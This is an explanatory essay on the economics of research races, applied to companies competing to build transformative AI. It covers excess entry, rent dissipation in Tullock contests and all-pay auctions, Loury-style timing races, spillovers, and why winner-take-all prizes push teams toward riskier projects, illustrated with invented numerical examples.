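# Why races for transformative AI draw researchers into long-odds bets, and when that is too much

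## What is a research race, and what does it mean to have low odds in one?

A research race is a contest in which several parties work on the same problem and the first or best solution takes most of the reward. Two drug companies chasing the same patent are in a research race, as were the scientists trying to work out the structure of DNA in the early 1950s. Economists began to model these contests formally around 1980, mostly with patents in mind. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm in the early models chooses once how much to invest, while in later models firms watch each other's progress, overtake one another, and sometimes get discouraged when they fall behind.

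Economists now use the same tools to study the companies racing to build transformative AI. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has used that term since 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Its staff mean the comparison literally. They point out that, on six measures of human well-being and empowerment, the first industrial revolution brought a larger change than the Black Death, the two world wars or the later waves of industry that people call the second, third and fourth industrial revolutions.

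Developers describe the prize as decisive partly because it is so large. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Developers also expect AI to help build better AI, so a short lead could grow into a lasting one. Amodei made that argument about countries, in a passage that appears in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important*. As for companies, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as claiming that the firm will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. However, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls a winner-take-all market unlikely.

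### The prize

The prize in a race is everything gained by winning, which may include profit, market position, credit or power. The clearest example is a patent, which gives one inventor the exclusive right to an invention. But a firm that reaches the market first often takes a large share of the profits even without a patent. In pure science, as Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) write in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, "priority is the prize", meaning that the reward is recognition for having been first.

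Tennis tournaments pay the runner-up, but science rarely does. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that this is because, once somebody has announced a solution, it is often impossible to find out how far behind the others were. This is partly because the losers learn from the announcement that the problem has a solution, which helps them solve it. They cite an estimate from a history of the transistor that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made one just from knowing that it was possible. A laboratory that produced a transistor a few months after the first would have struggled to prove that it had been close before the announcement.

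Economists call a reward rule winner-take-all when the winner gets the whole prize, and winner-take-most when something is left for the others. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that the pure form is an idealisation, since inferior inventions do earn money, though far less than their quality alone would suggest. Recent models of AI competition often soften the rule. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finishing line, but being ahead is still valuable because each firm's profit at any moment rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, keeps a distinct commercial prize but allocates it partly by chance, so arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning but does not guarantee the prize.

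All of these depend on there being an advantage to moving early, which is not always the case. For example, a country that built narrow-gauge railways could later be at a disadvantage to one that waited and built the better broad gauge. Dasgupta and Maskin note that if everyone knows in advance that latecomers will do better, the contest is a war of attrition, in which each party waits for another to move, and it requires a different analysis.

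### Technical odds and winning odds

People who call a project a long shot may mean that its technical odds are low or that its winning odds are low. Technical odds are the chance that the project solves the problem at all. A party's winning odds are the chance that it wins the prize, which also depends on its rivals. If nobody can win without solving the problem, winning odds can't be higher than technical odds, but they can easily be much lower.

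Suppose four equally strong companies each have an independent 90% chance of building some very capable AI system. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.99%. Since the four are alike, each has just under a 25% chance of winning the race. Each company is therefore likely to build the system but unlikely to win.

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, may be in roughly that position. A neolab is a new AI company that investors fund mainly to pursue a research idea, usually before it has a product or revenue. If its idea has a 2% chance of working, its odds of winning are at most 2%, and lower if a larger rival might get there first by another route or copy the idea once it works. So a neolab can have poor odds both of its idea working and of winning the race,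 while a frontier lab has poor odds on only one.

A competitor can also have the best technology and fail to gain from it, as Andrew Lohn argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University. A superior AI system first has to give its owner a specific competitive advantage. The owner then has to turn that advantage into profit or, for a state, military victory, while opponents try to prevent it. Lohn thinks AI will be decisive in some uses, but in many others the lead may be too small or too brief to matter much, or something other than AI may be the bottleneck. He writes mainly for policymakers, but the argument also applies to companies, since a company can build the best model in the world and still not win if the prize is profit.

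The historical record tends to make the odds in research races look better than they were. The sociologist Robert Merton collected cases in which several people independently made the same discovery, which he called "multiples". Even his collection leaves out most of the competitors, because historians of science seldom have data on people who worked on the same problem and got nowhere, or who solved a lesser problem instead. Dasgupta and Maskin infer from this that multiples understate how much effort went into duplicate work.

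### When a bet that usually fails is worth making

The expected value of a bet is its average payoff over many repetitions. It equals the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of winning 1,000, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 10. If the attempt costs 2, the expected gain is 8, so it is worth making even though it will fail 99 times out of 100.

This sum should use the winning odds. A researcher who is quite sure an idea will work may still be making a bad bet if five other groups are further along with it. In the example, the bet breaks even at winning odds of 0.2%, since 0.2% of 1,000 is 2.

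The calculation also assumes that the person who bets is risk-neutral, meaning that a certain 10 and a 1% chance of 1,000 are equally attractive. Dasgupta and Maskin assume this for most of their analysis. The assumption suits an investor with a hundred such projects better than a founder with one career. Even the investor cannot rely on the average, because a hundred independent bets at these odds cost 200 and return 1,000 on average, but there is about a 37% chance that all of them fail.

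So a bet with long odds isn't necessarily foolish, and society isn't necessarily wasting its money when many people make such bets at once.

The efficient level of effort is the amount at which total benefit to society minus total cost is greatest. Suppose that solving a problem is worth 1,000 to society, however many people solve it, and that any number of independent projects are available, each with technical odds of 1% and a cost of 2. The first project adds 10 in expected benefit. A second matters only if the first fails, so it adds slightly less, 9.9. In general, when *n* projects are already under way, one more adds

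10 × 0.99ⁿ

because it makes a difference only if all *n* of the others fail. With 100 projects running, the next adds about 3.7, which is still more than its cost. The added benefit drops below 2 only at the 162nd project. The efficient level is therefore 161 projects. Together they cost 322 and have about an 80% chance of solving the problem, so that society comes out ahead by about 480 on average. And on average more than 159 of the 161 fail.

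Overinvestment means effort or entry beyond the efficient level. In this example, overinvestment begins with project 162. People often confuse large total effort and low odds for each team with overinvestment. Here, effort is large and each team's odds are low, but the total is no greater than society should want.

Dasgupta and Maskin make the same point in general terms. Because nobody knows in advance which project will succeed, society usually benefits from running several at once. They allow one exception, for research in which large projects are so much more productive than small ones that it is better to put everything into a single effort. The arithmetic above also depends heavily on the projects failing independently. If all 161 teams had bet on the same idea and it was wrong, they would all have failed, and most of the money would have bought nothing beyond what the first team's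 attempt provided.

### Who solves it, and whether anyone does

Long odds can be rational for each party and parallel effort can be good for society, but Dasgupta and Maskin still doubt that competition produces about the right amount of research. Each competitor wants to be the one who solves the problem, which matters less to society than having it solved.

They illustrate this with two research teams, each of which either succeeds (S) or fails (F). The outcome (S, F) means that the first team succeeds and the second fails, and so on. Ignoring research costs, society is indifferent between (S, S), (S, F) and (F, S), because it gets the solution in all three and a second copy of the same discovery adds nothing. The only worse outcome for society is (F, F). But the first team prefers (S, F), where it has the prize to itself, to both (S, S), where it has a rival, and (F, S), where it gets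 nothing. It will spend money to turn (F, S) into (S, F), even though society gains nothing from the change.

The argument is not confined to plain success and failure. Let x₁ and x₂ be the quality of what the two teams produce, or, if the problem is one of speed, let a higher number stand for an earlier finish. Society uses only the better result, so its benefit is the larger of x₁ and x₂. One can rewrite that as

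max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

The second term on the right is the first team's contribution, which is the margin by which it beats its rival, or zero if it loses. But under winner-take-all, the first team receives all of x₁ if it wins. If its result is worth 10 and the rival's is worth 9, it collects 10 but adds only 1 to what society would have had anyway.

The biologist Peter Medawar wrote that if James Watson and Francis Crick had not discovered the structure of DNA, someone else would have, almost certainly Linus Pauling and almost certainly very soon. On that view, Watson and Crick gave the world the structure somewhat earlier, but they received credit for the structure itself.

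Paying inventors the full value of their work would not remove the conflict. Dasgupta and Maskin already assume that the winner collects the discovery's full benefit to society, and the conflict still appears. Actual winners often collect less, because research has spillovers, which are benefits that go to people other than those who paid for it. Spillovers give companies a reason to do too little research, so the two forces can work against each other. Dasgupta and Maskin leave open whether markets invest too much in research overall.

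Their argument suggests where a race may go wrong. It may attract too many entrants, or lead those already in it to spend too much. Dasgupta and Maskin derive the excess spending for a race between exactly two teams, and leave races that anyone can enter to other models. Competitors may also choose projects that are riskier than society would want, or too similar to one another, so that many teams explore only a few ideas.

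## Why do more people enter a race than the discovery justifies?

When a solution is worth 1,000 to society, and each independent attempt costs 2 and has a 1% chance of working, the efficient number of attempts is 161. But in a research race nobody is responsible for stopping entry at 161. Each team decides whether to enter based on its own chance of winning the prize.

Suppose the winner collects the full 1,000, so that the prize equals the value to society. Anyone may enter, and everyone knows the figures. If more than one attempt works, the fastest takes everything, and all the teams are equally likely to be fastest. With *N* entrants, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. Since the entrants are alike, each can expect an equal share of the winnings, so the average return is

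1,000 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ) / N.

With 161 teams in the race, the average return is 4.98. An attempt costs 2, so another team can expect to profit by entering. Teams keep entering as long as the average return is at least 2, until there are 496. The 497th would expect to get back slightly less than it spends.

| | 161 entrants | 496 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 322 | 992 |
| Chance that somebody solves the problem | 80% | 99% |
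| Winning odds of each team | 0.50% | 0.20% |
| Average return per team | 4.98 | 2.00 |
| What the last team adds for society | 2.00 | 0.07 |
| Net value to society | 480 | 1 |

The 335 extra teams together cost 670. They raise the chance of a solution from 80% to 99%, but that improvement is worth only about 191, so society ends up 479 worse off. The search uses up nearly all the value society stood to gain from the discovery. Yet none of the 496 teams has made a mistake, since each took a bet that covered its cost on average.

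### The entry externality

The 162nd team expects a return of 4.96, but it adds only 1.98 to society's expected return, because most of the time one of the other 161 teams would have solved the problem anyway. The remaining 2.98 comes from the other teams' expected winnings. Each of them loses a little under 0.02, which is too little to notice. This loss is the entry externality. An extra competitor lowers the winning odds of everyone already in the race and does not compensate them.

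Economists usually describe the problem as a gap between average and marginal returns. The marginal return is what one more attempt adds to the total, and it falls as the number of attempts grows. The average return falls more slowly because it still includes the large contributions of the early attempts. A newcomer expects to receive the average return but adds only the marginal return to society's total. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, give this as the standard reason why models of patent races predict too much entry. About 97% of what the 496th team expects to win would otherwise have gone to somebody else.

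The same thing happens in a fishery that is open to everyone, where part of a new boat's catch is fish that other boats would have landed. Luttmer (2021), in *Dynamic Urn-Ball Discovery*, describes undiscovered products as this kind of commons, which can attract too many attempts at discovery. A single owner of the problem would stop at 161 attempts, because any winnings the 162nd took from the others would already belong to the owner. But nobody owns an unsolved problem, and Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that patents do not fix this, because an inventor gets one only after solving the problem, when the crowding has already happened.

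The example also explains why very large prizes and very low odds tend to go together. Teams stop entering when the prize multiplied by each team's odds of winning is about equal to the cost of an attempt. Those odds therefore settle at about the cost divided by the prize, which here is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. If the prize and the social value both rise to 10,000, the odds fall to about 0.02% and the number of entrants rises to 4,999, but the efficient number rises only to 390. After a few hundred attempts somebody has almost certainly found the solution, so further attempts add little even when the solution is worth more.

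Too many teams would enter even if the technical odds were good. Suppose each attempt had a 90% chance of working instead of 1%, with the prize back at 1,000. Three attempts would then be enough for society, but 499 teams would enter, each again with about a 0.2% chance of winning. The share of effort wasted rises as the problem gets easier.

All of this assumes an endless supply of equally good teams, each available at a cost of 2. Hopenhayn and Squintani instead fix the number of researchers, so there cannot be too many overall, but there can still be too many on some problems and too few on others. In practice the supply is probably somewhere between endless and fixed, and part of a rich prize goes into higher pay for the researchers whom the rivals compete to hire. The extra pay is a cost to the companies, but for society it is mostly a transfer from companies to researchers. Society's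 main loss is the other work those researchers would have done.

### How much rivals spend once they are in

Teams in the entry example chose only whether to enter. Real competitors also choose how much to spend, and their spending can use up the prize's value even if only a few compete. Economists call it rent dissipation when competitors' combined spending uses up a prize's value. In the example, 496 teams spent 992 to compete for 1,000, so dissipation was almost complete.

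The standard model of spending is the Tullock contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. In its simplest form, each party's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a company that does 30% of the spending has a 30% chance of winning. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) presents a more general version, in which a function converts each player's effort into competitive strength and the chance of winning depends on shares of strength.

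Let the prize be *V*. If one party spends *x* and its rivals together spend *S*, its expected profit is

V × x / (x + S) − x.

Spending a little more raises the first term by V × S / (x + S)² per unit spent. The party should keep spending until this equals 1, the cost of the extra unit. If all *n* rivals are alike, they all spend the same amount, so S = (n − 1)x and x + S = nx. Putting these into the condition gives

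V × (n − 1)x / (nx)² = 1, and therefore x = (n − 1)V / n².

Together, n rivals for a prize worth V spend (n − 1)V / n. If the prize is 1,000, two rivals spend 250 each, for a total of 500. Four spend 187.5 each, for a total of 750, and ten spend 90 each, for a total of 900. As the field grows, each rival spends less, but the total approaches the value of the whole prize. Each rival's expected profit is V / n², which is 10 when there are ten rivals.

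Spending in a Tullock contest only improves the spender's odds of winning. Somebody receives the prize however little the parties spend, and if all four rivals halved their budgets, each would still have a 25% chance. In research, spending also makes a solution more likely or brings it sooner, so not every dollar of dissipated rent is waste. In the efficient version of the entry example, the 161 teams used up about 40% of what they could expect to win, and society was better off for it.

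The formula also depends on how spending turns into competitive strength. If strength grows only with the square root of spending, so that the first dollar is extremely productive and later ones much less so, the rivals spend half as much, and the total levels off at half the prize. *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) showed that total spending in large contests can approach the full prize even when the contestants differ, provided that returns diminish and the first dollar is not infinitely productive. But a lone leader can hold spending down. If one company gets four times as much out of each dollar as anyone else, total spending stays below 44% of the prize however many weaker rivals enter.

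In an all-pay auction, the party that spends most is certain to win, and the losers don't get their spending back. If one company spends 400, its rival can win by spending 401, and so on up towards 1,000, where giving up is at least as good as winning. But if one company gives up, the other needs to spend almost nothing, which makes it worthwhile for the first to compete again. No fixed pair of budgets is stable, so in equilibrium the rivals choose their spending at random.

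In an all-pay auction with two rivals, each is equally likely to spend any amount between nothing and *V*. A company that spends *b* beats its rival with probability b / V, so its expected winnings equal its spending. Each spends V / 2 on average, so together they spend *V*. With *n* rivals, each spends V / n on average, and the expected total is still *V*. Two competitors are therefore enough to use up the whole prize on average, whereas in a Tullock contest two competitors use up only half. About half the time, two rivals in an all-pay auction together spend more than the prize is worth.

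The result holds only if every party is risk-neutral and values the prize equally, and everyone knows this. If one company values the prize at 1,000 and its only rival values it at 500, their total expected spending drops to 375, because the weaker rival often stays out and the stronger one never has to spend more than 500. Risk aversion also tends to reduce spending. Most research involves enough luck that outspending a rival by a dollar doesn't guarantee a win, so the Tullock contest usually describes it better. The all-pay auction fits best if success depends mainly on scale.

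Neither model predicts that the parties will spend more than the prize on average. According to *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests*, expected spending can never exceed the prize in a Nash equilibrium, where each party does the best it can given what the others do. A party that expected to lose money could stay out. This holds only if the parties judge their odds correctly. If every team in the entry example believed its odds of winning were twice as good as they are, 999 would enter, and society would lose about 998. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* points out that economists have studied such biases much less than they have studied fully rational contestants.

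### Races against time

A contest with a fixed prize leaves out the main benefit society gets from research spending, which is earlier discovery. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) includes that benefit. In its model, each of *n* identical firms makes a single payment at the start and receives a random completion date in return. The firm with the earliest date wins.

The payment *x* sets the firm's hazard rate, h(x), which is the chance per unit of time that a firm still working on the problem will solve it now. A hazard rate of 0.2 a year means an average wait of five years. The rate stays constant, so a firm that has worked for four years without success is no closer than it was on the first day. If *H* is the sum of all the firms' hazard rates, the chance that a particular firm has won by time *t* is

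(h / H) × (1 − e⁻ᴴᵗ).

The first factor is the firm's share of the total hazard, as in a Tullock contest. The second is the chance that anybody has solved the problem by then. So a firm that spends more brings the discovery forward, which is good for everyone, but it also lowers its rivals' chances of winning, which is good only for itself.

Money that arrives later is worth less, and Loury allows for this with a discount rate *r*. If *V* is the value of the prize on the day somebody wins it, a firm's expected profit is

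V × h / (H + r) − x.

The net value to society is V × H / (H + r) minus everything the firms spend. In an invented example, let the prize V be 1,000, the discount rate r be 10% a year, and each firm's hazard rate be 0.02 times the square root of its spending, so a firm that spent 100 on its own would wait five years on average. Two competing firms will spend 121 each, and the discovery will arrive after 2.3 years on average. Society would do best if they spent 49 each and the average wait were 3.6 years, because the earlier discovery is worth less than the extra spending it requires.

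Loury found that each firm spends too much, even if the number of firms is fixed, and that too many firms enter. He proved the second result for research in which very small projects produce disproportionately little per dollar. Firms then keep entering until expected profits are zero, which leaves a finite number of firms, but more than is efficient. Each firm is also smaller than the size at which it would make the most progress per dollar. If small projects have no such disadvantage, even a very late entrant can expect some profit, so there is no limit to entry in the model.

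Loury also concluded that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, although the discovery still comes sooner because there are more of them. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, showed that this depends on when the firms pay. They replaced the single payment with a fixed cost at the start and a running cost that each firm pays until somebody wins. If *x* is now the running cost per year and *F* the fixed cost, expected profit becomes

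(V × h − x) / (H + r) − F.

With this change, each firm spends more as rivals are added. A firm that has paid everything in advance loses by facing strong rivals, because they make it more likely that its money will buy nothing. A firm that pays by the year faces the same danger, but strong rivals also shorten the time for which it has to keep paying. It can afford to run faster because the race will be over sooner. Here are the results for both models with the prize, discount rate and hazard function of the invented case:

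| Number of firms | Single payment: each firm chooses | Single payment: best for society | Yearly payment: each firm chooses | Yearly payment: best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 49 | 59 | 25 |
| 4 | 86 | 21 | 77 | 15 |

Going from two firms to four lowers each firm's spending in one model and raises it in the other. In both, each firm spends more than is best for society, roughly two and a half times as much with two firms and four to five times as much with four. Lee and Wilde did not overturn Loury's conclusions that firms spend too much and that too many enter.

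Most modern research looks more like the yearly version, since a company can usually cancel a project once a rival has won. There is also some evidence for the yearly version. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) found that among American listed companies, when a company's product rivals had 10% more accumulated research, its own research spending relative to sales was about 5.4% higher. This link was absent from 1985 to 1994 and appeared afterwards. The link doesn't prove that the companies were reacting to one another, because a new opportunity could have led all of them to spend more at the same time.

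### What the winner does not capture

Every result so far assumes that the winner's prize equals the whole value of the discovery. The winner usually gets less, because customers pay less than a new product is worth to them, competitors copy it, and later researchers build on it without paying. For most of the twentieth century, these spillovers led economists who wrote about research to worry mainly that markets would do too little of it. If spillovers are large enough, a race that wastes much effort may still attract less research than is efficient.

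Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tried to measure two opposite effects that a company's research has on other companies. The research gives useful knowledge to those working on similar technology, and it takes business from those selling similar products. The two groups only partly overlap, so they separated the effects by measuring closeness in technology from companies' patents and closeness in products from their sales. To establish cause and effect, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects. They found that knowledge spillovers outweigh the business taken from rivals, and that the gross return to society is at least twice the return to the company.

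Lucking and colleagues repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and nearly three times as many companies. They estimated that an extra dollar in a company's stock of research raises output across the economy by about 58 cents a year, while the company gains about 14 cents. The ratio is about four, up from about three when they applied the same calculation to the earlier results.

Only about 3.5 of the 14 cents come from the company's own higher productivity. The other 10 or so come from business taken from rivals. So in this calculation, roughly three quarters of the private reward for research is a loss to somebody else, as one would expect from the theory of races. Society still gains overall, because other companies gain about 54 cents from the knowledge.

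These figures depend on strong simplifying assumptions. Lucking and colleagues assume that all companies have the same sales, stock of research and links to other firms, and that half of what rivals lose in market value reflects lost output and the rest lower prices. When they used tax credits to isolate cause and effect, the estimated effect of other firms' knowledge on a company's market value fell by about two thirds. But the effect on productivity, which the 58 cents depend on, did not fall, so the main conclusion seems fairly solid as an average for listed companies. It may not hold for small entrants, since Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms produce lower social returns because they work more in technological niches.

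Another approach compares the whole economy's growth with everything it spends on innovation. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, note that the United States spends about 2.7% of its income on research and development and that its income per person grows by about 1.8% a year. If the research causes the growth, one year's spending makes the country permanently 1.8% richer. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth 36% of a year's income, or about 13 times what the research cost. An advantage of this method is that the cost includes failed projects and duplicated work, and business stealing cancels out because one company's loss is another's gain.

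Research may not cause all of the growth, and Jones and Summers show that the return falls if new businesses or learning on the job cause some of it, or if inventions take a long time to spread. They still find large returns after these adjustments. A more serious limitation here is that they calculate an average return, while overinvestment depends on the marginal return. If 300 teams had entered the race for a prize of 1,000, the average return to society would be about 1.6 for every 1 spent, but the next team would cost 2 and add only 0.49. Jones and Summers recognise this problem and estimate marginal returns separately.

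Returns to government research also look high. The economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens put the social return on federal research outside defence at 140% to 210%, according to *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025) from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, they consider this broadly in line with estimates for private research and for research as a whole. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, estimate that the worldwide return to U.S. public research is about twice the return within the United States. However, government laboratories and universities aren't usually competing for a commercial prize, so these estimates show how far knowledge spreads but are little help in judging how much of it a race would waste.

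### Reworking the sum

Suppose that solving the problem is worth 2,000 to society, while the winner still gets only 1,000. The number of entrants doesn't change, because teams respond to the prize, which is the same as before. But an extra attempt is worth making for society as long as 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99ᴺ⁻¹ is at least 2, which raises the efficient number of entrants from 161 to 230.

| Value of the discovery to society | Efficient number of teams | Teams that enter | Net value at the efficient number | Net value with all who enter |
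|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 161 | 496 | 480 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 230 | 496 | 1,342 | 994 |
| 4,000 | 299 | 496 | 3,204 | 2,981 |

Too many teams still enter, but the race is no longer close to worthless. If the discovery is worth 2,000 to society, free entry wastes about a quarter of the possible gain, and at 4,000 it wastes only about 7%. Society would be better off with this race than with no research at all. The discovery would have to be worth about 29,000, or 29 times the prize, for 496 teams to be the efficient number.

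Doubling the value of a discovery is not the same as doubling the return on the last dollar spent pursuing it, so the example doesn't show that spillovers of the size economists have measured are far too small to justify a race. Bloom and colleagues compare what additional research brings to society with what it brings to the company that pays for it, including the business that company takes from rivals. In the example, the 496th team expects a return of 2.00 but adds only 0.14 for society, even when the discovery is worth 2,000. If the race resembled the average in Bloom and colleagues' data, that team would add at least 4. So most industrial research must be much less crowded than this example, or its benefits must spread much further.

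If each attempt in the example costs 8 instead of 2, with the prize still 1,000 and the social value 2,000, only 47 teams find it worthwhile to enter. The efficient number is 92, so this race does about half as much research as society should want. The entry externality remains, because each newcomer still takes some of its expected winnings from the others. But with so few teams there is less to take, and the benefits that the winner fails to capture matter more.

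One can therefore tell whether too many or too few teams enter a race by looking at the last one to enter. The ratio of its expected winnings to the part of them that it does not take from its rivals is about 1.3 with 47 teams and about 29 with 496. If the discovery is worth more to society than the prize multiplied by this ratio, too few teams enter. Otherwise, too many do. A larger prize draws in more teams without making the late ones much more useful, so the danger of overinvestment is greatest when the prize is enormous compared with the cost of entering.

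This also means that an average for the whole economy cannot show whether any one race draws too many entrants. Most companies' research aims to improve their own products, often with few rivals working on exactly the same thing. The case that markets underinvest in such research is strong. A race with a famous problem, a huge prize and hundreds of capable entrants could easily be an exception. The winner may also take more than the discovery is worth to society, if much of the prize is profit that older companies were already making. Excess entry is then worse than in the original example.

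### Harm to outsiders

Spillovers can also be harmful. Research may cause accidents or pollution, or the discovery itself may hurt people who had no part in the race. These losses reduce the race's value to society but not to the competitors, unless the law makes the competitors pay for them.

If each attempt does 1 unit of damage to outsiders, its true cost is 3, but the team still pays only 2, so the same 496 teams enter. With a social value of 2,000, the efficient number of teams falls from 230 to 189, and the net value of the race falls from 994 to 498. With a social value of 1,000, the race now destroys about 495 more than it creates, even though every team breaks even.

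Harm from the discovery itself happens only if somebody succeeds. If the solution has a one-in-ten chance of causing damage of 20,000, the expected damage is 2,000, which cancels the entire benefit, so the efficient number of teams is zero. But 496 still enter if the damage falls on others. The extra teams waste money and also make the damage more likely, because they raise the chance of success from 80% to 99%.

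The timing of a discovery can also matter, because outsiders may need a few years to prepare for a new technology, or researchers may need them to make it safe. In Loury's race, the two firms delivered the discovery after 2.3 years, but 3.6 years would have been best for society even without counting any benefit from waiting. Counting such a benefit would make the best date even later, but the firms would still spend the same amount to arrive first.

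## Does winner-take-all competition favour riskier projects?

Teams in a race choose what to work on, as well as whether to enter and how much to spend. One project may reliably produce a modest result, while another produces either something remarkable or nothing. If the number of teams is fixed, does the prize push them towards riskier projects than society should want?

To isolate risk, economists compare projects with the same average result. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a project's range towards both ends without changing the average. For example, a project whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 3 to 6 is a mean-preserving spread of one whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 4 to 5, and both average 4.5. A risk-neutral researcher who works alone and keeps whatever the project produces has no reason to prefer either.

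### Why a wider spread pays

Dasgupta and Maskin use these two projects to show the effect of a rival. The firm with the better result collects that result's full value, and the other gets nothing. Firm 2's result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 4 to 5, and firm 1 starts with the same kind of project. The better of the two results averages 4.67, so each firm expects half, or 2.33.

Now firm 1 switches to the project that ranges from 3 to 6. A third of the time its result is below 4 and it certainly loses. Another third of the time it is above 5 and it certainly wins. Otherwise the two firms have an even chance, so firm 1's winning odds are still one half. But its wins are now worth more, because results above 5 average 5.5. Its expected reward becomes

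1/3 × 5.5 + 1/3 × 2.33 = 2.61.

That is a gain of about 0.28. The very low results don't offset it, because a loser gets nothing whether its result is 4.2 or 3.1.

Society also gains, because it uses only the better result, but only by about 0.22. The remaining 0.06 comes from firm 2. Firm 2 still wins half the time, but it now loses some contests in which its result was close to 5 and instead wins some in which its result was close to 4.

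If switching costs 0.25, firm 1 switches and gains about 0.03, while society loses about 0.03. At a cost of 0.20, firm 2 switches too. The better result then averages 5, but the two switches cost 0.40, leaving society with 4.60. It would have had 4.67 if neither firm had switched, and 4.69 if only one had.

Dasgupta and Maskin generalise this in what they call Proposition 5. Let f(x) be the probability density of a firm's result, which measures how likely results near *x* are. They prove that competing firms choose excessively risky projects if

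1 + (x / f) × (df / dx) > 0.

This means that x × f(x) rises with *x*, so a result twice as good must be more than half as likely.

The condition comes from how firm 2's expected winnings depend on firm 1's result, *x*. If *x* rises slightly, firm 2 loses the contests it would have won with a result of about *x*, so its expected winnings fall at the rate x × f(x). If that rate rises with *x*, firm 2 loses more when *x* goes up by some amount than it gains when *x* goes down by the same amount. A mean-preserving spread of firm 1's result does both, so it lowers firm 2's expected winnings.

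The condition requires plenty of probability near the top of the range. No project whose results have no upper limit can satisfy it everywhere, because the density must fall faster than 1/x somewhere for the probabilities to add up to one. A lot of research is probably like this, with great discoveries much rarer than good ones. Firms may still take too much risk when the condition fails, but Proposition 5 no longer guarantees that they will.

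### Long shots that society should want

Suppose twenty researchers each choose between a safe project and a long shot. The safe project always produces a result worth 1, while the long shot has a 5% chance of producing a result worth 10 and otherwise produces nothing. The two cost the same, the long shots succeed or fail independently, and researchers who tie for the best result share its value. The long shot is worth only 0.5 on average, so a researcher with no rivals would choose the safe project.

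If all twenty researchers choose the safe project, they share a reward of 1 and get 0.05 each. A researcher who switches to a long shot can expect 0.5. Others follow until 19 are working on long shots and one on the safe project. That last researcher collects 1 if every long shot fails, which happens 38% of the time, so the expected reward is 0.38. Switching to a long shot would lower that to 0.32, so the researcher stays. The other 19 expect 0.33 each, and any of them who went back to the safe project would have to share its reward and would expect only 0.20.

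Society also does best with 19 long shots and one safe project as a fallback, which produce a result worth 6.60 on average. Twenty long shots would average 6.42, and twenty safe projects would produce a result worth 1. About 18 of the 19 long shots fail on average. A single safe project is worth more on average than a single long shot, but a second safe project adds nothing to the first.

The exact match between researchers' choices and what society should want depends on the numbers. If the safe result were worth 0.8 instead of 1, the last researcher would also take a long shot, and society's expected result would drop from 6.53 to 6.42. This twentieth long shot adds only 0.19 for society, but the researcher expects 0.32 from it. The difference comes from the same externality that draws too many teams into a race.

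Start-ups that hope to sell themselves to a larger company face a similar choice. *And the Winner is* (Henkel, Rønde and Wagner, 2014) models one established firm and many entrants who compete to develop the best innovation, which the established firm then buys. According to a summary by Henkel's university, TUM (*Why start-ups do radical innovations*), the entrants tend to choose approaches that are more likely to fail but more valuable if they work.

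However, a start-up can also profit when other projects fail, like the researcher with the safe project. *Being the best or being the only one* analyses one start-up and one established firm, and finds two strategies that can each make sense for the start-up. It can spend heavily in the hope of having the most valuable project, or spend little in the hope of having the only one that works. The resulting mix of projects is inefficient because the firms are partly competing over how to divide the gains.

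### Why economists disagree

In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, the risky project is symmetric, so it doesn't change anyone's odds of winning. Lopsided gambles do change them. Suppose again that both firms start with results between 4 and 5. Firm 1 can switch, at no cost, to any of three projects that also average 4.5:

| Firm 1's new project | Change for firm 1 | Change for firm 2 | Change for society |
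|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 3 to 6 | +0.28 | −0.06 | +0.22 |
| 10% chance of 9, otherwise 4 | −1.43 | +1.72 | +0.28 |
| 90% chance of 5, otherwise 0 | +2.17 | −1.88 | +0.28 |

The last two projects are equally good for society, but firm 1 would refuse the 10% chance of 9 and pay a great deal for the 90% chance of 5. With the first, it loses nine times out of ten, and most of the benefit of its gamble goes to firm 2, which wins more often. With the second, it narrowly beats firm 2 nine times out of ten and otherwise fails completely. Competition can therefore discourage long shots even while it encourages other kinds of risk.

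Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, studied races in which firms choose how uncertain their discovery dates are. They found that the gap between the risk firms choose and the risk that would be best for society depends on how lopsided, or skewed, the distribution of dates is. It also depends on risk aversion, since competitors who can't bear a failure will avoid gambles that would be worthwhile on average.

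In *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, de Meza and Klette (1986) showed that if the dates are symmetric, a winner-take-all patent race never leads to too little risk and may lead to too much. This contradicts a 1980 paper by Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz.

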